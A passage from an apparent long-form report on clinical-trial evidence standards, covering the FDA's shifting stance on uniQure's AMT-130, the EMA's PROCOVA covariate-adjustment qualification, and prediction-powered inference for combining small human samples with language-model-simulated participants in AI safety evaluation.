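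After the three-year results came out, uniQure met the FDA on 29 October 2025. Five days later, uniQure (2025) announced that it believed the agency no longer agreed with the plan. In December, uniQure (2025) reported that, according to the final minutes, the data were "currently unlikely" to provide the main evidence for an application. The company and the FDA met again on 30 January 2026. In a letter included in the Huntington's Disease Association's *UniQure has released an announcement about their progress with the FDA* (2026), the company said the FDA could not agree that the comparison was sufficient and had strongly recommended a randomised, double-blind trial with sham surgery.

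The company said this reversed what the FDA had agreed in writing. On 5 March, an unnamed senior FDA official called AMT-130 a "failed product" when speaking to reporters and denied any such agreement. BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial* quotes the official as saying that staff had searched the records for a promise and found none. According to the official, the FDA had asked for a control group within the trial from the beginning, as it had for Huntington's treatments for at least two decades.

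The accounts are partly compatible, because the FDA could agree to a type of evidence without promising to find it convincing. In uniQure's own announcements, the FDA agreed only that the data "may" be adequate, and the official said the agency always has to see the data first. But the objection that outside patients never expected to benefit applied just as much in November 2024 as it did a year later. If the FDA considered that objection decisive, uniQure needed to know before it built an application around Enroll-HD.

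They also disagreed about what a sham operation would involve. uniQure's chief medical officer, Walid Abi-Saab, said patients would spend up to 12 hours under anaesthetic while surgeons drilled partway into the skull. Patients might then wait two or three years to learn that they had not been treated, by which time they could be too ill to benefit. The official said the FDA wanted only an anaesthetic and one to three small cuts in the scalp. A government spokesman added that uniQure had already performed sham surgery on ten patients.

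In June 2026, the FDA changed its position again. uniQure (2026) announced that the agency would accept the three-year analysis as the main basis for an application, and would consider a confirmatory trial without sham surgery. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, connects the decision with the departures of FDA commissioner Marty Makary and another senior official, Vinay Prasad. Makary had earlier complained of pressure to approve a treatment, delivered by brain surgery, that had shown no benefit at the end of its randomised period. He didn't name the product, but the description fits AMT-130.

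The FDA rejected this three-year analysis in January and accepted it as the basis for an application in June, before uniQure published any four-year results. BioCentury (2026) describes the June decision as a counterweight to the agency's earlier rejection of external-control data, and one that other companies developing drugs for rare diseases can now cite. Those companies may find it hard to tell what precedent it sets. If acceptance depends on who runs the agency, a company can't tell from the published criteria whether to spend years on an external comparison or on a randomised trial.

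uniQure applied for approval in the United States and the United Kingdom, as uniQure (2026) announced on 2 September, almost four weeks before it published the weaker four-year results. Those results weren't part of the American application. The FDA accepted the application for review on 2 November and aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. Accepting an application for review doesn't mean the agency finds the evidence convincing. It has tentatively planned a meeting at which outside experts could discuss the data in public.

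uniQure is also preparing a randomised trial of about 200 people. Around two-thirds will receive AMT-130 and the rest will receive standard care, and researchers will compare how well the two groups manage everyday activities over three years. Randomisation should make the groups comparable at the start, and the researchers can try to keep both groups in the study. But without sham surgery, participants will know whether they had the therapy. The trial will therefore leave open part of the FDA's original question about expectations, particularly because the main outcome is a rating of how people cope with work, money and chores.

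### Why an external control worked for cerliponase alfa

The FDA approved cerliponase alfa in 2017 with an external control and no randomised comparison. The drug treats CLN2 disease, a rare form of Batten disease in which children lack an enzyme that brain cells need. They usually develop normally until seizures begin at around three, and lose the ability to walk and talk within a few years. The drug replaces the missing enzyme, and doctors give it through a device implanted in the head.

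*Study of Intraventricular Cerliponase Alfa for CLN2 Disease* (Angela Schulz, Temitayo Ajayi and colleagues, 2018) compared 23 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. On a scale from 0 to 6 for movement and language, the treated children lost an average of 0.27 points every 48 weeks, and the untreated children lost 2.12. The drug slowed the disease by 87%, calculated with the formula uniQure uses.

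Bias alone could explain this only if the treated children would have declined at about an eighth of the usual rate without treatment. That is very hard to believe of a disease with a known genetic cause and a rapid, well-documented course. Untreated children lost about a third of the scale in a year, so the difference was soon obvious and researchers had less time to lose patients from the study. In Huntington's disease, uniQure had to look for a difference of about one point after three years.

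The outcome was also easier to judge. A child's parents and doctors may be as hopeful as any Huntington's patient, but a child can't keep walking for years after others with the same disease have stopped just because they are hopeful. Ratings of early language loss depend more on the observer's judgment. The FDA approved the drug specifically to slow the loss of walking.

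## Why regulators accept a digital twin as a covariate

Few drugs work as dramatically as cerliponase alfa, so most trials still need a randomised control group. A digital twin can also help in these trials by making the comparison between the two groups more precise. In September 2022 the EMA qualified a method for this called PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), meaning it accepts the method for the main analysis of a drug trial under certain conditions. PROCOVA comes from Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company that builds digital twins of patients.

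This decision covers only randomised trials with real control groups. It does not permit replacing control patients with digital twins, although people sometimes read it that way. The twins supply one extra fact about each participant, which statisticians use the same way they use age.

### The three steps

According to the EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), researchers first train a model to predict a patient's later outcome from facts recorded at the start, using data from past patients who didn't receive the new drug, such as the placebo groups of earlier trials. They then measure how well its predictions correlate with the actual outcomes of other past patients who resemble the people they plan to recruit, and use that correlation to work out how many participants they need. Finally, they run the trial with a randomised control group and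 adjust its result for the predictions.

A participant's prognostic score is the outcome the model predicts for them under the control condition. In *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology*, Charles Fisher (2024) of Unlearn describes a full digital twin as a forecast of all the outcomes a participant might have in the control group, with a probability for each. The prognostic score is the average of that forecast, so PROCOVA uses only one number from each twin.

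Researchers were already adjusting for such scores. Some heart trials adjust for the Framingham risk score, which predicts cardiovascular disease. PROCOVA's last step is an ordinary analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which statisticians have used since the 1930s.

### Why a bad prediction doesn't bias the result

In its simplest form, the regression is

Yᵢ = β₀ + τTᵢ + β₁Sᵢ + εᵢ

Yᵢ is participant i's outcome, Sᵢ is the prognostic score, and Tᵢ is 1 for people who receive the drug and 0 for the control group. The last term, εᵢ, is the part of the outcome that the others don't explain. The analyst wants to know τ, the effect of the drug. Fitting the regression to the trial's data gives

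estimated τ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b(S̄₁ − S̄₀)

where Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the drug and control groups, S̄₁ and S̄₀ are their average scores, and b is the estimate of β₁.

Suppose patients on an Alzheimer's drug lose an average of 3.6 points on a memory test and control patients lose 4.4, an apparent benefit of 0.8 points. By chance, the drug group was slightly worse off at the start, and the model predicted that it would lose 6.4 points without the drug and the control group 6.0. If b is 0.5, this 0.4-point difference in predictions means that the drug group should have lost 0.2 points more than the control group without the drug, so the adjusted benefit is 1.0 point.

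The model in this example predicted much larger losses than the 4.4 points the control patients actually lost. This error doesn't matter because the formula uses only the difference between the two groups' average scores. Random assignment makes the expected difference zero whatever the score measures, even shoe size. If the score is unrelated to the outcome, b will be close to zero and the adjustment will barely change the result. The analyst still has to estimate one more number from the same data, which reduces precision about as much as losing one participant.

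The same gloomy predictions could ruin a trial that had no control group. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, gives the estimate for that design as

estimated τ = average of (Yᵢ − Sᵢ) among treated patients

Suppose the drug does nothing and everyone loses four points, but the model predicts a loss of six because care has improved since its training data was collected. This formula would give the drug an estimated benefit of two points. PROCOVA would give an estimate close to zero, because real control patients would also have lost four points. As Yang points out, accurate predictions for past patients don't guarantee that this bias is small.

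The EMA therefore concluded that type I error control and unbiased estimates are "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model". Researchers can apply the same principle to simulated responses if they also collect some human ones.

In Unlearn's own simulations, training the model on the wrong kind of patient lost most of the possible gain from adjustment, but it didn't make the estimates worse than they would have been without the model. The company generated 10,000 trials of 500 people in each of several situations and compared the estimated effects with the true one. When the past patients resembled the participants and their outcomes followed a complicated pattern, adjustment cut the average squared error from 7.73 to 1.85. When the model had learned from a different kind of patient, the error fell only from 7.65 to 6.79.

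*On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) found that the confidence intervals for a drug's effect were almost identical whether or not the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the model, even when the model was trained on only 100 patients. The study treated 200 participants from an HIV trial as a new trial and trained the model on 100, 200 or 400 others.

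### The conditions

The guarantee depends on randomisation, so it doesn't extend to a trial with an external control.

The score must also use only data collected before treatment starts. If it included a memory test from the third month, the drug might already have improved that result, and adjusting for the score would remove part of the effect the trial is supposed to measure.

The company must fix the score in advance, using data independent of the trial. During the EMA's public consultation, the drug company MSD warned that a sponsor could build several models and keep the one that gave the best result. The EMA replied, in its *Submission of comments on Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™) with responses* (2022), that its opinion already stressed the need to specify the score beforehand.

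In *Covariate adjustment* (2023), a talk giving his personal views, Andreas Brandt, a statistician at Germany's drug regulator, describes a harder case. A company's only major trial gives a p-value of 0.08 without the score and 0.01 with it, and the score comes from a machine-learning model that nobody else uses. The 0.01 is valid only if the company named the adjusted analysis as its main one before seeing the results. Brandt also asks whether regulators are giving up clinical interpretability for small p-values, since a doctor may not be able to tell what such a score represents. He says some developers have proposed keeping their models confidential and giving companies only the scores, but he thinks the models should be public.

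Finally, the trial must be large enough, because the mathematical results are approximations that improve as the sample grows. The EMA recommends a calculation that gives slightly wider confidence intervals in small trials. It also notes that a model trained on control patients may predict their outcomes better than those of treated patients, which can raise the risk of a type I error when the groups are of unequal size. Robust standard errors, which allow the amount of unexplained variation to differ between groups, correct for this.

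### How many participants a prediction saves

If ρ is the correlation between the scores and the outcomes, adjustment reduces the variance of the estimated effect to about 1 − ρ² of what it was. The required sample shrinks in the same proportion. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a two-sided type I error rate of 5%,

participants per group = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (1 − ρ²) / d²

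where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The table shows the results for an effect of 0.3.

| Correlation | Participants per group | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 159 | 9% |
| 0.45 | 140 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 63 | 64% |

The formula squares the correlation, so predictions that correlate only modestly with outcomes save little. Unlearn told the EMA that correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 were now feasible for a variety of outcomes. But its researchers' 2020 paper introducing the method, *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues), cites a rule of thumb that a good model explains 10% to 30% of the variation, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.32 to 0.55.

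A company that overestimates the correlation will recruit too few people. If it recruits 131 per group because it expects a correlation of 0.5, but the real figure is 0.3, the chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to about 72%. If the score turns out to be useless, the chance falls to about 68%. The risk of approving a useless drug stays at the planned level, so the company bears most of the consequences, though participants will also have joined a trial that was less likely to give a clear answer.

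To reduce this risk, the company can lower the expected correlation before calculating the sample size. In *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021), Unlearn suggests multiplying the correlation by 0.95 if the model performed about equally well on at least two outside datasets, and by 0.90 if there was only one. A 10% reduction lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.45, which raises the required sample size from 131 to 140 per group. Unlearn recommends testing still lower values if standard care has changed or an important measurement is likely to be missing for many participants. If there is no outside dataset, it recommends against using PROCOVA. The EMA welcomed these rules of thumb but warned that they may not cover every source of uncertainty.

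### The gain in an Alzheimer's trial

Unlearn demonstrated the method on a completed trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in people with Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had given DHA to 238 people and a placebo to 164, and measured the change in their cognitive test scores over 18 months. Using data from 6,919 other patients, Unlearn trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a deep-learning model. It then reanalysed the trial and calculated how many people a similar trial would need.

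| Adjustment | Estimated effect, with 95% margin of error | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 ± 2.03 | 402 |
| Random forest score | −0.11 ± 1.96 | 361 |
| Deep-learning score | 0.28 ± 1.88 | 343 |

None of the analyses found a significant effect of DHA. The margin of error shrank by 3% with the random forest and 7% with the deep-learning model. The savings of 10% and 15% in participants were calculated from the correlations between the models' predictions and other patients' outcomes, after those correlations were reduced by 10%.

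The trial's margins of error allow a rough check on those calculations. Squaring the margins shows that the variance fell by about 7% with the random forest and 14% with the deep-learning model. This implies correlations of about 0.26 and 0.38 in the trial, compared with 0.36 and 0.43 in the earlier data. By this estimate, reducing the correlation by 10% was about right for the deep-learning model but not nearly enough for the random forest, although one trial can't show how typical that is. Unlearn also left out everyone who had dropped out, which the EMA said would not be acceptable for regulatory purposes.

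Most trials wouldn't go without adjustment in any case, since researchers can adjust for ordinary covariates such as age and initial test results. When Schuler and colleagues reanalysed the DHA trial this way, 37 ordinary covariates reduced the margin of error from 2.02 to 1.72. Adding the random forest score reduced it only to 1.69. The figure of 1.72 may be too low, because the regression had more than 70 terms and the EMA warns that the kind of formula they used can be considerably biased in small samples. But a simpler comparison also suggests a small gain. Unlearn's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues* estimates the sample needed with PROCOVA, as a share of that needed with ordinary adjustment, as

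(1 − B²) / (1 − A²)

where B is the score's correlation with the outcome and A is that of the ordinary covariates. In the historical data that Schuler and colleagues used, the best single covariate had a correlation of 0.39 and the model 0.44. The ratio is 0.95, so the model would save about 5% of participants compared with adjusting for one part of a memory test.

Results from another Alzheimer's trial are similar to those from the DHA trial. In *Assessment of AI-generated digital twin (DT) methodology*, Wang, Florian and colleagues (2025) applied PROCOVA to an earlier trial of 453 patients run by the drug company AbbVie. According to Yang, who works at AbbVie, PROCOVA reduced the unexplained variance by about 9% to 15% for selected cognitive outcomes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, a review of AI in dementia research, notes that an independent team achieved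 comparable gains with a much simpler method, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of the most similar past patients. A twin that generates a patient's whole medical future may therefore be more complex than covariate adjustment requires.

### The EMA's limits

The EMA did not qualify any procedure for building the model. It said it couldn't foresee whether prediction would work for every disease, and it warned that machine-learning models can overfit, or learn patterns peculiar to their training data. A new treatment can also make past patients' outcomes a poor guide to those of a new control group. The regression can scale the score up or down to suit the trial, but it can't change the weight the model gives to age or a blood test. An ordinary regression estimates those weights from the trial's participants.

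Partly for this reason, the EMA wants companies to justify why they expect a digital twin to improve on ordinary adjustment. A score that is only a weighted sum of covariates adds nothing if the regression already includes them, because the regression can estimate the best weights itself. Any gain has to come from more complicated patterns, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients.

Two academic statisticians, Kelly Van Lancker and Stijn Vansteelandt, told the EMA that they recommended against PROCOVA even though it was valid. They argued that in large trials, historical data offer no gain in precision over the trial's own data without untestable assumptions. The EMA replied that a lack of evidence for a gain was not a reason to advise against the method, and that comparing the two approaches would be valuable. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood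 estimation* (2025) describes an alternative that builds the score from the trial's own data. Historical data seem most likely to help when a trial is too small to train a complicated model.

Others who responded to the consultation thought the draft promoted the product. The International Society for Clinical Biostatistics wrote that it "reads like marketing". The EMA agreed to separate the company's statements from its own more clearly, and added that it was qualifying PROCOVA as an acceptable method, not as the best one.

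The qualification covers only continuous outcomes, such as test scores. Whether a patient puts off a doctor's visit is a yes-or-no outcome, and adjustment can change what some measures of such outcomes mean. *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (FDA, 2023) gives an invented example in which half the patients have a certain biomarker. Among these patients, 80% recover with the drug and 33.3% on placebo. Among the others, 25% recover with the drug and 4% on placebo. The drug multiplies the odds of recovery by 8.0 in each group, but by only 4.8 in the whole population. Both figures are correct, but they are different estimands, so the company has to specify beforehand which one it will estimate.

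One solution in the FDA's guidance is to fit a model of participants' chances of recovery, use it to predict everyone's chance with and without the drug, and compare the two averages. This gives the effect on the whole population while still using the covariates to improve precision. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) covers outcomes such as survival time.

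Even where the method works, the EMA doesn't want trials to shrink too far, because trials also have to detect side effects. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 100, a trial with 175 treated patients has an 83% chance of including at least one case. With 131 treated patients, the chance falls to 73%, and a better prediction of how patients would fare without the drug doesn't make up for that loss.

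### The FDA's guidance

The FDA reached much the same position without qualifying PROCOVA. In its 2023 guidance, it recommends adjusting for the covariates most strongly associated with the outcome and says companies can use earlier studies to construct prognostic indices. A linear adjustment is valid even if the model misrepresents how the covariates affect the outcome. The guidance also applies to non-inferiority trials, for which the FDA doesn't recommend external controls. The guidance doesn't cover adjustment with machine-learning methods.

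Unlearn had asked the FDA to review PROCOVA in a pilot programme for new drug-development tools. The FDA declined because existing guidance already covered the method. In its comments, which Fisher reproduces, the agency agreed with the EMA that PROCOVA is a special case of ANCOVA and is valid if the score comes from independent data. But it said that PROCOVA "may or may not" be more precise than traditional adjustment, and that it is usually good practice to calculate the sample size as if there were no adjustment. A company that followed this advice would recruit 175 people per group in the earlier example and treat any gain from the score as extra protection against an inconclusive result.

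### Fewer control patients

A company that does count on the gain can shrink the control group alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it could keep 175 people on the drug and recruit about 105 control patients instead of 175. Patients may welcome a better chance of receiving the drug, and Unlearn promotes this use of its twins. This use may also be one source of the belief that the EMA approved artificial control groups. But the estimated effect would still depend on how those 105 real people fared.

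Yang ranks uses of digital twins by how much of a trial's data a model generates, and finds that regulatory precedent is strongest for adjusting with a prognostic score and weaker when the model generates more of the data. *Causal inference and digital twins* describes fully synthetic control arms as still under regulatory evaluation. To get one accepted, a company would have to show that its model's predictions are right on average for the people in that trial, which PROCOVA does not require.

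## Combining a small human sample with many simulated responses

PROCOVA tolerates inaccurate predictions because every trial that uses it still has real control patients. The symptom chatbot's makers could get similar protection by recruiting a few hundred people and using their answers to correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Recruiting nobody would mean relying on a simulator's record of matching people in earlier studies, and Hullman and colleagues argue that no such record can support a firm conclusion about a new task.

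### The argument against relying on past agreement

The argument is about confirmatory research, which aims to establish a result rather than look for ideas. It assumes that a confirmatory estimate should approach the true human value as the sample grows. A simulation meets this standard only if the estimate still approaches that value when simulated answers replace human ones.

Agreement between simulated and human responses on past tasks is a fair guide to agreement on a new task only if the past tasks are representative of the new one. They may not be if the model was trained on them but not on the new task. Hullman and colleagues therefore say the model should not have been trained on any task of the relevant kind. Researchers usually can't check this, because the companies behind the largest models don't publish their training data.

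Even if the simulator is as accurate on the new task, its small errors can still make the result wrong. Suppose 30% of chatbot users put off a needed visit, compared with 24% of an equally large control group, and the simulator predicts 27% for both. Its overall average is right and each group's is off by only three points, but the six-point effect has disappeared. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis using those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

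Researchers have to compare simulated and human answers on the new task to rule out errors of this kind. Hullman and colleagues conclude that confirmatory claims need human data from that task. Researchers who could be sure without such data that the errors were harmless would have little need for the simulation.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by three Spotify researchers (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion about A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. It calls tests on simulated responses "correct only by assumption". The paper treats a simulated response as a surrogate outcome, as a trial might measure blood pressure in place of heart attacks. A company can use past experiments to learn how to predict human responses from simulated ones. But the predictions work for a new treatment only if the simulated response captures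 every way the treatment affects people. If a new chatbot reassures patients through its tone, and the simulator reacts only to the medical content, the predictions will fail, and past experiments may give no warning.

This argument shows that past agreement guarantees nothing, but past agreement is still evidence. A simulator that had predicted hundreds of similar experiments, including unpublished ones, would deserve some trust on the next. Hullman and colleagues also describe a way to get a statistical guarantee without collecting human data on every task. A team lists all the scenarios it cares about and randomly chooses which ones people will answer. The simulator's accuracy on those scenarios is then an unbiased estimate of its average accuracy on the whole list, even if the simulator has memorised some of the scenarios. The guarantee covers only the average, so the simulator could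 still be badly wrong about the scenario that matters most.

### Why exploratory work can manage without a guarantee

Much of what developers do with simulated users is exploratory. A team with 40 possible warnings could try them all on simulated users and test the best three with people. If the simulator ranked the warnings badly, the human test would probably expose the mistake, and the team would have lost some time and money. The usual alternative is a small human pilot, in which a warning may win largely by chance. Hullman and colleagues accept that simulation carries less risk when human participants test whatever it selects.

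They still doubt it will make the search much more efficient. Most effects in behavioural research are small, so even a slight bias in the simulator can produce many false leads. In one set of simulated experiments they cite, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

For safety work, missed harms seem more worrying than false alarms. If a team follows up with human participants only on the harms the simulation found, it can catch false alarms but not the harms the simulation missed.

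### How the correction works

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies it to studies of human behaviour. In a mixed-subjects design, human responses are the gold standard, and a language model's predictions are extra observations that may or may not be informative.

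Suppose the chatbot's makers recruit 500 people and record whether each one puts off a needed visit. The simulator predicts the same outcome for each of them, using only facts known beforehand. It also makes predictions for another 5,000 people, for whom the team has the same background facts but no outcome. Then

human-corrected estimate = average simulated response of the 5,000 + average of (human response − simulated response) for the 500

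If 30% of the 500 put off the visit, and the simulator predicted 20% for them and 22% for the other 5,000, the estimate is 22 + (30 − 20) = 32%. The simulator's predictions are ten points too low, but this bias cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The same sum can be written as 30 + (22 − 20), which raises the human result by two points because the simulator's predictions suggest that the 500 happened to be slightly more cautious than the wider population.

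Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate as

variance = Var(simulated response) / N + Var(human response − simulated response) / n

where N is the 5,000 and n the 500. The team can shrink the first term cheaply by simulating more people. The second depends on the human sample and on how much the simulator's errors vary from person to person. A poor simulator's errors can vary more than the human answers themselves, and the correction then makes the estimate less precise than the human average alone.

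Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

tuned estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average of the 5,000 − simulated average of the 500)

With λ = 1, this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 only the human average is left. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = Cov(human, simulated) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(simulated)]

If the simulated responses are unrelated to the human ones, the covariance is close to zero and so is λ. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would make λ about 0.3 and the estimate 30.6%.

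The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulated responses. If ρ is the correlation, Chen, Guo and Li's variance formula for the tuned estimate implies

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × N / (n + N)]

The table gives the effective sample size for 500 people. For a correlation of 0.3, it is 500 / (1 − 0.09 × 5,000 / 5,500), or 545. The column for the untuned estimate assumes that simulated responses vary as much as human ones.

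| Correlation | Untuned, 5,000 simulated | Tuned, 5,000 simulated | Tuned, unlimited simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 333 | 545 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 455 | 647 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 714 | 902 | 980 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from 5,000 simulated responses to an unlimited number adds the equivalent of only four or five people, and improving the simulator would help far more.

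### The same arithmetic as covariate adjustment

With many simulated responses, a study needs about 1 − ρ² times as many people as it otherwise would, as with a prognostic score. The correction also avoids bias for the same reason as PROCOVA. The two simulated averages come from random samples of one population, just as PROCOVA's average scores come from randomised groups, so their expected difference is zero however bad the predictions are.

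The formula uses the correlation between individual people's responses and the predictions for those same people, but evaluators could easily use a correlation between group averages by mistake. *SimulatorArena* reports a correlation of 0.77 for tutoring, based on averages for 27 groups, which would suggest that 500 people are worth about 1,085. The correlation for individual conversations was 0.36, which makes 500 people worth about 567. Peng and colleagues tested digital twins whose average correlation with their human counterparts was 0.197, and with those twins 500 people would be worth only 518.

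### Estimating a treatment's effect

The 30.6% in the example is the share of chatbot users who put off a visit. To find out how much of that the chatbot causes, the team has to assign people at random to use it or not, and then correct the results for both groups. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe seven ways to estimate the effect. Some of them take advantage of the fact that a simulator can answer for the same person under both conditions:

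effect = average of (S₁ − S₀) for the simulated people + average error in the chatbot group − average error in the control group

S₁ and S₀ are a person's simulated responses with and without the chatbot. Each error is the human response minus the simulated one. A persona that is cautious in one condition will usually be cautious in the other, so subtracting S₀ from S₁ removes much of the variation between people.

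In van Loon and Kanopka's worked example, adding 1,000 simulated people to a sample of 200 real ones reduces the standard error from 0.133 to 0.096, about the same improvement as recruiting 90% more people. But they invented the data and generated the predictions from the outcomes, with correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77, so the example is not evidence of how well language models predict people. Even with predictions this good, their software would spend little on simulation. With a budget of $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, it recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, compared with the 1,000 people the budget would cover without simulation.

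### What the correction assumes

The people in the human sample and the people being simulated must come from the same population. If the 500 are young volunteers from a recruitment website and the 5,000 personas represent all adults, the simulator's errors measured on the volunteers may not match its errors for other adults. Researchers can reweight the human sample if they know how it differs from the population. Invented personas cause the same problem, because a random mix of ages, jobs and illnesses isn't a sample of any real population.

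The standard formulas also assume independent sampling. Ten conversations with each of 50 people contain less information than one conversation with each of 500, so a margin of error calculated as if the two were equivalent will be too small.

The simulator must use the same model, prompt, and kind of information in both samples. For example, some of the GPT-4o rankings that Kirk and colleagues collected relied on participants' own conversations, which wouldn't exist for the additional people in a larger simulation.

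Using the same human answers both to improve the simulator and to correct it can bias the estimate. Suppose the true rate is 30%, and the team rewrites its prompt until the simulator predicts 26% for the 500 people. Some of this improvement comes from fitting their particular answers, so the simulator predicts only 22% for the other 5,000. The corrected estimate is then 22 + (30 − 26) = 26%, four points too low. To avoid this, the team can use some people's answers for tuning and the rest for correction. Choosing λ from the same answers causes a milder version of the problem. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend cross-fitting, which uses each half of the human sample to set λ for the other half.

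Finally, the human sample has to be large enough, both overall and in every subgroup the team wants to report on separately. The guarantee holds on average over many samples, and Hullman and colleagues stress that no method can promise an unbiased result from a single one.

### When the human sample leaves out a vulnerable group

Suppose one patient in ten has severe health anxiety. Among the other patients, 30% put off a needed visit. Among the anxious patients, the rate is 60%, because they keep returning to the chatbot for reassurance. The simulator predicts 20% for both groups. The true overall rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 33%.

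If recruiters exclude anxious people, perhaps to protect them, the measured error is ten points and the corrected estimate is 30%. The team may have simulated hundreds of anxious patients, but the correction for them comes entirely from people who aren't anxious. The estimate for the anxious group alone is also 30%, half the true rate. Simulating more patients wouldn't help. Tuning λ wouldn't either, because its value depends on how well the simulator predicts the people who took part.

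Including anxious people in proportion to their numbers would remove the bias from the overall estimate, but the sample would include only about 50 of them. The margin of error for their own rate would be about 14 percentage points, and a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it only to about 13. To estimate that rate more precisely, the team would have to recruit extra anxious patients and give each one less weight in the overall average.

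*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested how well a correction carries over to groups that nobody sampled. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi measured their average error on each question in seven of the countries and used it to correct the results for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Data from other groups is therefore better than none, but two-thirds of the error remained. The correction helped most on questions where the models were wrong by a similar amount everywhere, but it is hard to know whether that holds for a group without sampling it.

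The six models were often wrong in the same way, with 58% of the variation in their errors common to all of them, so evaluators can't rely on disagreement between simulators to reveal which groups they get wrong. Zerhoudi also compared pairs of countries and set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, as if to ask people instead. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were still off by more than ten points, down from 63.7% before that step.

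### Gains in real studies

The gains so far have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with only 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They simulated the remaining respondents in four ways, two using prompting and two using fine-tuning.

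| Method | Average error | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | |
| Untuned correction | 7% to 19% | −43% to −32% |
| Tuned correction | 3% to 5% | +1% to +7% |

The ranges cover the four kinds of simulation, averaged over the three questions. The correction removed most of the error, but nearly all of that improvement came from the human answers. After tuning, 100 people plus the simulator were as informative as 101 to 107 people alone on average, and 114 in the best case, which was the diet question with detailed personas. An evaluator who used the untuned version would have done better with the human answers alone. Krsteski and colleagues also found that most of the human answers should go towards correction and few towards fine-tuning, although many researchers use them all for fine-tuning.

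The best results in both studies imply a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human responses. The models were small or are now old, and stronger ones may do better. However, *Validating language models as study participants* (Hullman, 2025) points out that noise in human behaviour limits how much any simulator can add.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that by the time researchers have enough human data to measure the simulator's bias reliably, they may have enough to answer the question without the simulator. Whether the extra precision is worth the effort depends on the size of the study. At van Loon and Kanopka's prices, a 13% gain on 10,000 human answers would save over $6,000, while a 14% gain on 100 answers would save $70.

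Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the human sample by minimising

expected loss = n × c + M × ℓ × Pr(error in the estimated effect > κ)

Here n is the number of people in the study, c is the cost per person, M is the number of eventual users, ℓ is the loss per user if the company makes the wrong choice, and κ is the largest error that wouldn't matter. If millions of patients will use the chatbot and a wrong decision could seriously harm them, the second term is large and justifies a large human study. Simulated responses could make that study somewhat more precise, but the study would still be necessary.

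### Use in AI evaluation

The clearest application to AI evaluation uses a model as a rater. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examines whether language models change the substance of their answers to questions about the 2024 US presidential election when given information about the user's politics or background. People and GPT-5-mini both rated how much pairs of answers differed.

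Each combination of a model and two user descriptions needed its own estimate, so each had few human ratings. Emmenegger and colleagues used the ratings from all the other combinations to learn how GPT-5-mini's scores relate to people's, then corrected the result with human ratings from the combination being estimated. This narrowed the confidence intervals considerably when human ratings were scarce. They also proved that using ratings from other combinations improves on ordinary tuning only if the relationship between the two sets of scores is nonlinear, because λ already accounts for a linear one.

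The correction will probably be more useful for raters than for simulated patients. Hullman notes in a reply to a reader of her post that people who label texts tend to agree with each other more than participants in experiments do, so a model can predict their labels better. No published safety evaluation seems to have used the method with simulated users who stand in for the people a chatbot might harm. It might add little there, judging by Bean and colleagues' medical study. Their simulated patients' success at naming a relevant condition had no apparent relationship with real people's, so λ would probably have been close to zero and the corrected estimate close to the result from the human sample alone.

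## Applying the regulatory criteria to a safety evaluation

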